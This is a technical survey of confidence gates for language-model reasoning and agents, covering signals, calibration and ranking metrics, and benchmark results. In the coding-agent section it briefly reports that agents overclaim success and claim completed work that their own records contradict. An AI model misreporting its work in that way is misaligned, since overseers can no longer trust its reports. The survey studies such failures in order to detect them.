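# Using a language model's confidence to stop, repair or restart its reasoning, and how often the signal misleads

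## What a confidence gate is and how its errors are counted

A confidence gate is a rule that changes what a language model does next when a score crosses a threshold. The score estimates how likely the model's work is to be right. It may be a percentage that the model writes out, a figure computed from its token probabilities (the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or word fragment), or the output of a separate checker, called a verifier. When the score crosses the threshold, the system may abandon the work, accept the current answer, repair part of the work and continue, or go back and generate again.

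Confidence gates often monitor step-by-step reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a parking lot that has 3 cars when 2 more arrive. A model can answer "5" at once, or first write that there are 3 cars, that 2 more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5. This written working is a trace, and a step is any piece of it that a gate can score, such as a line or a paragraph.

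Language models generate text partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce two different traces and two different answers. Wang and colleagues sampled many traces for one problem and returned the most common answer, ignoring the working. They called this method self-consistency, and it is also known as majority voting. It relies on the assumption that correct traces reach the same answer by different routes, while mistaken traces reach different answers.

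An agent is a language model that acts as well as writes. At each step it reads the history so far and chooses an action, often a call to a tool, and its environment returns an observation. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) defines this process formally. The sequence of actions and observations is called a trajectory. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on long web searches. The agents had two tools, one to query Google and one to read a page, and could make up to 80 calls per question.

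### Where the idea comes from

Declining to answer when unsure is older than language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) connects it to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970. For language models, the usual starting points are two papers from 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer, then asked the same model whether the answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right far more often than its answers in general. But the probabilities poorly matched how often the answers were right unless the prompt included worked examples. In the other paper, on majority voting, Wang and colleagues used 40 traces per problem to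 raise the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Majority voting is still widely used, but gains of that size are no longer common. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that on newer models, accuracy levels off early and sometimes falls as samples are added. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that these problems can't be identified from the agreement among a few samples or from the spread of their token probabilities.

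One reason may be that reasoning makes mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off with everything else fixed. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons; for the smaller model on the MATH-500 problem set, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Voting did not lose much overall, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the vote could matter. Weighting the votes by confidence did not beat the plain count in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, once Althoubi had corrected for the number of tests. Agreement between traces is some evidence of correctness, but weaker evidence than was assumed in the original argument for voting.

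### Signal, threshold and action

A gate consists of a signal that supplies a score, a threshold, and the action that follows. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate in which the model first answers a question without reasoning, and the system computes a score *s* for that answer. If *s* is at or above the threshold *τ*, the direct answer stands. Otherwise, the model answers the question again with reasoning switched on.

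The parts of a gate can be changed independently, and a result about one part does not carry over to a gate that differs in another. Lewis-Lim and colleagues kept the rule fixed and compared four signals. The true-or-false question from 2022 was the best of the four for Qwen3-32B, but for GPT-OSS-20B it often did worse than choosing at random which questions to answer with reasoning.

A gate can halt a trace because confidence is low, or end it early and take the answer because confidence is high. Halting is meant to get rid of bad work, but it can discard a trace that would have reached the right answer. Answering early is meant to avoid reasoning that is no longer needed, at the risk of accepting a wrong answer too soon. A signal may suit only one of these purposes, because it can be reliable at low scores and close to noise at high ones, or the reverse.

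### What the score is about

A confidence score may estimate whether the current step is right, whether the current answer is right, or whether the whole task will succeed. These can differ within the same task. A trace may contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer, and an agent may pursue a fruitless search, drop it, and succeed by another route.

Token probabilities measure how expected a step's wording was, which is easily confused with whether the step is correct. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may give a logically flawed step a high probability, and may give a correct step a low one because the step is unusual.

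Confidence scores can also be right for every step and still give the wrong score for the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent must succeed at two steps that both depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is the right confidence for each, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the task. But the task actually succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. The step scores are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine the task's chance of success.

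For agents, "this step is right" may also have no clear meaning when many different actions would work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore trains an agent to state the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given its history so far. Hathidara also warns that such a score can look good because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the attempt is nearly over. A gate that decides whether to abandon an attempt and retry the same task needs the score to reflect how the attempt is going.

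### Calibration and ranking

Calibration and discrimination make a confidence score useful, and researchers measure them separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct work above incorrect work.

A small example can illustrate all the usual measures. A model gives 20 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 10 of them, of which 7 are right, and 60% to the other 10, of which 5 are right.

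Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Here the gaps are 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and since the bins are the same size, the ECE is 0.15. A perfect score is zero. The choice of bins affects the result, and Lin and colleagues note that it can even change which of two methods scores better.

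The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right answer given at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one at 90% scores 0.81. Lower is better. The average over the 20 answers is 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would score by stating 50% every time.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 35 pairs and the two tie in 46, so the AUROC is (35 + 23) / 96, or about 0.60. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

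If the model gave the same 20 answers but scored each one 60%, its calibration would be perfect, since 12 of the 20 are right, but a gate couldn't use the scores because no threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones. If it instead scored every right answer 99% and every wrong one 95%, its calibration would be very poor, but it would still rank every right answer above every wrong one.

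| Scores on the same 20 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten, 60% on ten | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% on the right ones, 95% on the wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The ECE in the last row uses ten bins of equal width, so all 20 answers fall in the top bin. A gate set at 97% would separate that row's right answers from its wrong ones without a mistake. A gate set at 50%, by someone who took the percentages at face value, would never fire. Whether a good threshold exists depends on how well the scores rank the answers, but calibration matters when people choose the threshold by reading the score as the probability that an answer is correct.

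The measures also disagree in real systems. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on trivia questions to predict whether a model would know the answer, then tested it on other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic and only 0.69 on Python programming problems, but its Brier score was better on the programming problems (0.16, against 0.19 on arithmetic). Li and colleagues had agents state their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the end of a trajectory separated success from failure with a mean AUROC of 0.85, but its ECE was still 0.34.

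The same agents' stated confidence was a good guide to whether a finished answer was right, but halfway through the trajectory neither it nor any other signal in the study had a mean AUROC above 0.60 for predicting the eventual outcome. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to agents changing direction, since confidence in a line of search is of little use for predicting the outcome once the agent has dropped it. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of trajectories contained at least one change of direction.

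A predictor can also reach a high AUROC without using the content of the attempt. In Hathidara's recordings from three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, which was better than the agent's trained confidence in two of the environments.

### False triggers, missed errors and the base rate

A gate designed to detect problems makes a false trigger when it fires on work that was correct or would have succeeded, and misses an error when it does not fire on work that is wrong or will fail. Other gates end reasoning early when the confidence score is high. Such a gate does harm if it stops on a wrong answer, and wastes computation if it lets the model keep reasoning after reaching a right one.

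The usual term "false positive" is best avoided because papers use it for opposite errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use it for a missed error, where a verifier rewards an incorrect response. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) also uses it for missed errors, in this case wrong programs that a weak verifier accepts. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on robot control, the false positive rate is the probability of a false trigger, where the monitor fires during a run that succeeds. The meanings differ because the verifier papers treat "correct" as the positive verdict, while the robot-control paper treats "failing" as positive. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) calls the rate of false triggers the "false-cut rate".

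Developers usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Lewis-Lim and colleagues built a gate and chose its threshold to preserve accuracy. With that gate, the smallest model reasoned on 51% of all questions even though it had already answered them correctly, and it skipped reasoning that would have fixed a wrong answer on only 1.2%. Those false triggers mostly waste tokens. They reduce accuracy only when the second attempt turns a right answer into a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls this change a regression and the opposite change a rescue. Accuracy improves when rescues outnumber regressions.

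The share of a gate's alarms that are right depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a model produces 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong, and the gate fires on 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones. It then fires on 40 wrong steps and 95 correct ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are right. It misses the other 10 errors. If half the steps were wrong, the same gate would raise 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, and about 89% of its alarms would be right.

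*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives a real example of the same arithmetic. Its detector is meant to catch runs in which an agent reports success on a task it failed. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of all runs caught 72% of these false successes, but half of the flags were wrong. These figures imply that only about 7% of all runs were false successes.

A gate's share of correct alarms should be judged against the overall error rate. In the example of 1,000 steps, 30% of the alarms are correct, which is still useful because only 5% of all steps are wrong. Li and colleagues tested an alarm that fired halfway through a trajectory whenever stated confidence was below 90%, and 64% of its alarms were correct. The average failure rate was 62%, so an alarm on every trajectory would have been correct almost as often.

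## Choosing a signal: stated confidence, token probabilities, trial answers and internal states

How often a gate's alarms are right depends on the signal it uses, and a developer's choice of signal is limited first by access to the model. Some signals require only the model's written output. Others require its token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The most demanding signals require the activations inside the network, which in practice means running a model whose parameters are public.

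### Asking the model

Stated confidence requires the least access to the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked models for their best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct, and told them to consider the difficulty of the task and the limits of their knowledge. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model. But the model generates the number as text, and nothing in the procedure makes it match how often the model is right.

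P(True), a method from 2022, asks the model whether its proposed answer is true. The system offers "(A) True" and "(B) False" as replies and reads the probability of "A" as the next token. This takes one more pass through the model, without generating more text. Kadavath and colleagues got better results when they first showed the model many of its own sampled answers to the same question, but generating those samples takes far more compute than asking about one answer.

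### Margin and perplexity

Two other scores use probabilities that the model has already computed while writing its answer, so they need almost no extra computation. One is the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.55 and option C a probability of 0.40, the margin is 0.15.

Perplexity covers every token of the answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens in which token $t$ had probability $p_t$,

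$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of about 1.67, compared with 1 if both tokens had probability 1. Higher perplexity means lower confidence, so a gate that detects low confidence triggers when perplexity rises above the threshold.

### Deciding whether to reason at all

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared these four signals in the gate described earlier, which has a model reason only when its direct answer scores too low. They tested three open models on about 10,000 questions from seven sets, including common sense, law-school admission, school arithmetic and graduate-level science questions. For each signal, they used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that required the least computation while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning.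 They then applied that threshold to the remaining questions and repeated the procedure with 100 random splits.

The table gives the share of questions on which each model still had to reason. The last row is for an ideal gate that perfectly separates right direct answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| P(True) | 96% | 74% | 91% |
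| Margin | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Ideal gate | 46% | 32% | 42% |

Stated confidence saved almost nothing on any model. Margin and perplexity were the best signals for GPT-OSS-20B but useless for the other two models at this level of accuracy. On Qwen3-32B, their scores fell within a narrow range, so a threshold could barely separate them.

The token savings were smaller than the table suggests. With the margin, GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on about a third of the questions but saved only 65 of the 483 tokens that reasoning added per question, probably because the skipped questions were easy and its reasoning on them would have been short anyway. With P(True), Qwen3-32B saved 171 of 879 tokens and Qwen3-8B saved 87 of 1,265. The ideal gate would have saved 187 tokens on GPT-OSS-20B, 447 on Qwen3-32B and 564 on Qwen3-8B. It would also have raised accuracy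 by four or five points over always reasoning, because reasoning would never have replaced a correct direct answer with a wrong one.

Results also depended on the task. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some common sense, the two larger models could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 30–50% fewer tokens. The arithmetic problems offered little room for savings because most direct answers were wrong. The graduate science questions offered more, but the signals distinguished poorly between right and wrong direct answers. A developer therefore has to compare several signals on the intended model, using questions like those it will face, rather than choose one from published averages.

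### Token confidence

The signals so far score an answer. To score the reasoning before it, a gate needs something that it can compute at every token. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the token confidence at position $i$ as the negative mean log-probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens there:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j),$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th likeliest token.

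With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have natural logarithms of about −0.02, −4.61 and −4.61, which give a score of about 3.1. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have logarithms of about −0.92, −1.20 and −1.20, which give a score of about 1.1.

Nearly all of the 3.1 confidence score comes from the two very unlikely tokens, and the most likely token contributes almost nothing. When one token has most of the probability, little is left for the others, so their logarithms are large negative numbers. The minus sign turns these into a high score.

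The lowest possible score is log *k*, when all *k* tokens are equally likely. This minimum is about 1.1 for three tokens and 3.0 for twenty, so a threshold chosen for one value of *k* can't be used for another.

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that token confidence measures how peaked the distribution is, regardless of which token the model writes. In the first example, random sampling will sometimes select one of the 1% tokens. When it does, token confidence at that position is still 3.1, while perplexity would rise sharply.

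A system can average token confidence over a step or a whole trace. Fu and colleagues warn that averaging over the whole trace can hide a stretch of low confidence, so systems that use confidence to halt a trace usually average over a moving window.

### Improbable but correct, probable but wrong

Token probabilities can be lower for a harmless choice of words than for a repeated mistake. Suppose a model is solving the parking-lot problem from earlier, with 3 cars and 2 more arriving. It might begin its next line with "So", "Now" or "Therefore", each with a probability of about a third. Whichever word it writes has a low probability, even though all three lead to the same sum. Now suppose the model has already written "3 + 2 = 6". It may then give the next line, "the lot has 6 cars", a probability close to 1, because token probabilities take the earlier text as given.

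Researchers often measure how uncertain the next token is by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several tokens. Most tokens in a reasoning trace have low entropy, and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the few high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", because the reasoning can branch there. But many of these forks make no difference to the argument. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "company" and "company's". In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning the solution, and most of the others were variations in phrasing or calculation.

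*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that when token entropy is averaged over a reasoning step, the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total, and the average works as a rough count of transition words. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that a small reasoning model's token confidence fell sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces. On competition mathematics, incorrect traces contained slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in correct traces.

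Token probabilities still carry some information about correctness. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that when the likeliest token has a low probability, the next token is less often correct, whatever the size of the model. Judging whole reasoning steps is harder. Liu and colleagues tested how well several scores ranked correct steps above wrong ones, using three models and three sets of problems. Entropy reached AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance level, and P(True), applied to single steps, reached between 0.40 and 0.53. The average likelihood of a step's tokens scored below 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set. Its lowest AUROC was 0.25, meaning that a wrong step had a higher likelihood than a correct one about three times out of four. In that case, intervening at the least likely steps would have worked less well than choosing steps at random.

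### Trial answers

A system can test how a reasoning step affects the model's answer instead of scoring the step's wording. It interrupts the trace, asks for an immediate answer, and measures the probability the model assigns to that trial answer.

For multiple-choice questions, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, append "Final Answer:" after each reasoning step and run the model once to get the probabilities of the option letters, which they rescale to add up to 1. The model writes nothing further, so a trace of eight steps needs eight short passes. The method requires token probabilities and a fixed set of answers that begin with different tokens. For open-ended questions, the model has to write out the trial answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes DEER, a method that has the model write a trial answer at points where its reasoning changes direction, then averages the highest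 token probability at each position in that answer.

Yu and colleagues combined the step scores into one score for the whole trace. Let $q_i$ be the probability, after step $i$, of the model's final answer. Their best version averages the $q_i$ with weights $e^{\beta i/T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so that later steps count for more. If three steps have probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95, the plain average is 0.68 and the weighted average with $\beta = 5$ is 0.90.

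On four sets of questions, this score had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.82 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Entropy and perplexity, averaged over the whole output, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59. But the score depends on the final answer, so it can only be computed for finished traces. A gate in the middle of a trace would have to track the current leading answer, which may change.

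Later steps separated right answers from wrong ones better than early steps did, but Yu and colleagues found that the gain from favouring later steps levels off. At the very last steps, the models tended to assign near-certain probability to their answers, right or wrong. Some models reach high confidence too easily even before that. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models were less accurate when stopped on trial-answer confidence alone than when stopped because they generated the end-of-reasoning marker after a trial answer.

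### Resampling a step

Agreement between samples can be used to score a single reasoning step, not just a final answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) keep the question and all the earlier steps fixed and have the model write the next part ten times, using up to 200 tokens each time. A judge then decides which continuations are consistent with the original step. The step's score is the fraction that are consistent, so seven out of ten gives 0.7.

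This method needs no token probabilities, only a way to make the model continue from a partial trace, but it takes a lot of computation. Gani and colleagues scored at most 20 steps per trace, which can still require 200 continuations and 40,000 tokens, not counting the judging. A high score shows that the model tends to repeat the step, which it may do even when the step is wrong.

Liu and colleagues compare 20 whole traces for each question and give a step a high score if it matches the structure that correct solutions share. The trained version of their method detected wrong steps with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.81, the best result in seven of the nine combinations tested. It learns from traces whose final answers are known to be right or wrong. On questions that require several facts, replacing the known answer with the majority answer lowered the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.57 for the weakest model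 but barely changed it for one of the others.

### Predictors trained on internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a step or an answer is correct. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but training one requires labelled examples, and the probe may fail on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on.

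Chen, Hu and Hong built a predictor for individual reasoning steps in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (AAAI 2026). Each training example consists of a question, some correct steps, and a next step that is either true or false. When the question is whether coral is an animal, a true next step is that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and a false one is that they photosynthesise. They first trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The best heads, mostly in the middle layers, distinguished true steps from false ones with up to 85% accuracy. A final classifier combines the most accurate heads into one confidence score.

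They then used the score to guide a search. At each point the model proposes several next steps, and the system keeps the one with the highest average of the predictor's score and the step's token probability. Over five sets of problems, this raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 49.6% to 53.3%, compared with 52.7% for majority voting. The 70-billion-parameter model improved from 68.2% to 71.5%, compared with 70.6% for majority voting. Running the same search with the model's own true-or-false judgement in place of the predictor is a more direct test, and it scored 1.7 to 3.2 points lower on the three Llama models. On a newer 7-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning, the method scored 77.6%, hardly better than the 77.5% achieved with a separate step-scoring model.

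Chen and colleagues measured the predictor's calibration on finished answers without step-by-step reasoning, where it had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94 for one Llama model. These results do not show how well it works on reasoning steps.

Two papers tested whether hidden states reveal anything that a reader of the text could not find. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a trace would end in the right answer, and compared it with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 on both Qwen3 models they tested, while the text classifier's was 0.78 on one and 0.77 on the other. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe applied after 48 tokens of reasoning reached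 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a word-frequency classifier. But a language model fine-tuned to read the question and the same 48 tokens reached 0.77.

Subhnil and colleagues also had the models continue incorrect traces from many points, to find out where they could still reach a correct answer. In some traces, the model had no realistic chance of success after one particular step. A gate that goes back and tries again might help most on these traces, but on the larger model the probe gave 81% of them at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the incorrect traces that stayed recoverable throughout. None of the individual probes they tested located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed its position from the length of the trace. However, the labels came from a small number of continuations per step and may be too noisy to show what the probes can do.

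### Whether the wording of a trace matches other signals

Traces also express confidence through phrases such as "clearly" or "maybe I should check". A gate based on these phrases would need no special access to the model. Gani and colleagues tested whether such wording matches the other signals, using seven models and five sets of difficult questions. A judge model rated how decisive the wording of each step was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared these ratings with the agreement among ten resampled continuations.

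The match was poor, with a rank correlation of 0.16 for steps and 0.10 for whole traces. A rank correlation is 1 when two scores put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Decisive wording tracked token confidence much better, at 0.45 for steps and 0.63 for whole traces. But token confidence itself depends on wording, as the dips at "Wait" show, so these higher correlations are less reassuring than they look. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly found a strong correlation between the probabilities of certain discourse words and the confidence that models reported for their traces.

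Some hedging seems to be a style that models learn in training. Gani and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the fine-tuned version's wording was less decisive on average (0.46, down from 0.80), but its token confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was higher (0.79, up from 0.74). Prompting models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference to how closely their wording matched their token confidence.

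Decisive wording also doesn't mean that a model is usually right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 6% correctly. The decisiveness of its wording still averaged 0.68, and its resampled steps agreed with the originals 65% of the time.

### The signals compared

| Signal | Access needed | Added cost | What it measures | Main weakness |
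|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | The model's own estimate that its answer is right | Saved almost no reasoning in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short pass | Whether the model judges a given answer or step true | Useful on some models, worse than random on others; near chance on single steps |
| Margin | Token probabilities | Almost none | The lead of the top option over the next | Scores can bunch too closely to separate |
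| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | How expected the written tokens were | Penalises unusual wording |
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the top *k* tokens | Almost none | How peaked the next-token distribution is | Falls at harmless transition words; stays high on copied mistakes |
| Trial answer | Usually token probabilities, and a way to interrupt the trace | One pass per check, or a short answer | How settled the current answer is | Tends towards near certainty at the last steps, right or wrong |
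| Resampled step | Text, and a way to continue a partial trace | About ten continuations per step, plus a judge | Whether the model would repeat the step | Expensive; repeated mistakes score well |
| Hidden-state predictor | Activations and labelled examples | Training, then almost none | Whatever the training labels record | May add little to a good reader of the text |

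## Checking whether a model's confidence tracks correctness, and what recalibration can repair

Developers can use past tasks with known outcomes to test whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right (calibration) and whether it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong (ranking). Coding agents have done badly on both tests.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

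In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems. The solutions change 107 lines across four files on average, and an attempt could take about 15 minutes. Tests then showed whether each solution worked.

A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the probability of success. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished solution, once with a standard prompt and once with instructions to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

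| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished, standard review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
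| Finished, asked to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

After a standard review, the models predicted success on 73%, 77% and 61% of tasks, but the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Predicting each model's true success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, where lower is better. The models' actual predictions scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time.

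The reviews also barely distinguished successful solutions from failed ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Across the three models, 72% of failed solutions received an estimate of at least 70%, so a 70% acceptance threshold would have let most of them through.

The sample is small, and Gemini 3 Pro solved only 22 of the tasks. For the standard review, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5. The reviews may therefore carry a modest signal or none, but the overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance.

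For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than the standard reviews did, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution raises the reviewer's confidence. On one task, involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the setting's exact name. After seeing a solution that looked sound, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

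Confidence mostly fell during the attempt, but by about as much on successes as on failures, and the two averages stayed within five percentage points of each other. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the decline brought the average estimate closer to the true success rate, and ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both points, so the better calibration would not have helped a gate separate successes from failures. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 points on attempts that failed, so a gate that halted work when confidence dropped would have been slightly more likely to halt attempts that would have succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64 by the halfway point.

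On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were overconfident about each other's solutions as well as their own, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own solutions and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's. The poor ranking may be specific to coding, because Li and colleagues' web-research agents ranked their finished work much better.

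These figures come from February 2026 and may not hold for newer models. More recent evidence is indirect. *AgentSWE* (October 2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents to order, and reports that the coding agents claim to have completed work when their own records contradict it. This is a similar kind of overclaiming, but the finding doesn't measure calibration.

### Calibration at different depths of reasoning

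The evidence is mixed on whether a model's confidence becomes more accurate as the model reasons for longer, and much of that evidence comes from small or older models.

Zhao (2026) reports the opposite for token probabilities in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*. Zhao had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve 300 school arithmetic problems and converted the average log-probability of each step into a score between 0 and 1. ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Individual steps had no labels, so Zhao compared each step's score with whether the final answer was right. The result therefore shows how well the scores predict eventual success, and a correct step counts against the score if the final answer is wrong.

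The rise in ECE may also have little to do with confidence. At the first step, all 300 scores were between 0.802 and 0.818. When scores are almost constant, ECE is roughly the gap between that constant and the accuracy, which was 63% here, giving about 0.18. If the scores stayed near 0.81, an ECE of 0.312 at the eighth step means that about half of the traces that got that far were right. These longer traces probably belong to harder problems. The rank correlation between step number and ECE was also only 0.27 (p = 0.45), whereas the steady rise Zhao describes would give 1.

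Scoring every step can still find more errors than scoring the whole response once. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compares the two methods on arithmetic problems, where the model used a calculator at each step, and on conversations, where each answer is a step. The table gives AUROCs for four of the paper's scorers.

| Scorer | Arithmetic, whole response | Arithmetic, each step | Conversation, whole response | Conversation, each step |
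|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Score from token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Model trained to predict errors | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

In the conversations, every scorer did better when it scored each step than when it gave the whole conversation a single score. A single score had to cover many chances of error. The model answered 81% of individual questions correctly but got only 16% of conversations entirely right. On arithmetic, stepwise scoring made the token-probability score worse than chance, and Mavi and colleagues think the calculator's output distorted the probabilities. The judge also did much worse on arithmetic when it scored one step at a time.

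Whether to score each step or the whole response also depends on what the gate is for. In 60 of 879 arithmetic responses, the model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The trained scorer detected 60% of these when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole response. If the gate is meant to catch only wrong final answers, those detections are false triggers.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on five sets of questions, and found that their stated confidence became less reliable with more reasoning. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Increasing the reasoning effort from low to high made them more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong. This fits the tendency of confidence in trial answers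 to approach certainty late in a trace, whether or not the answers are right.

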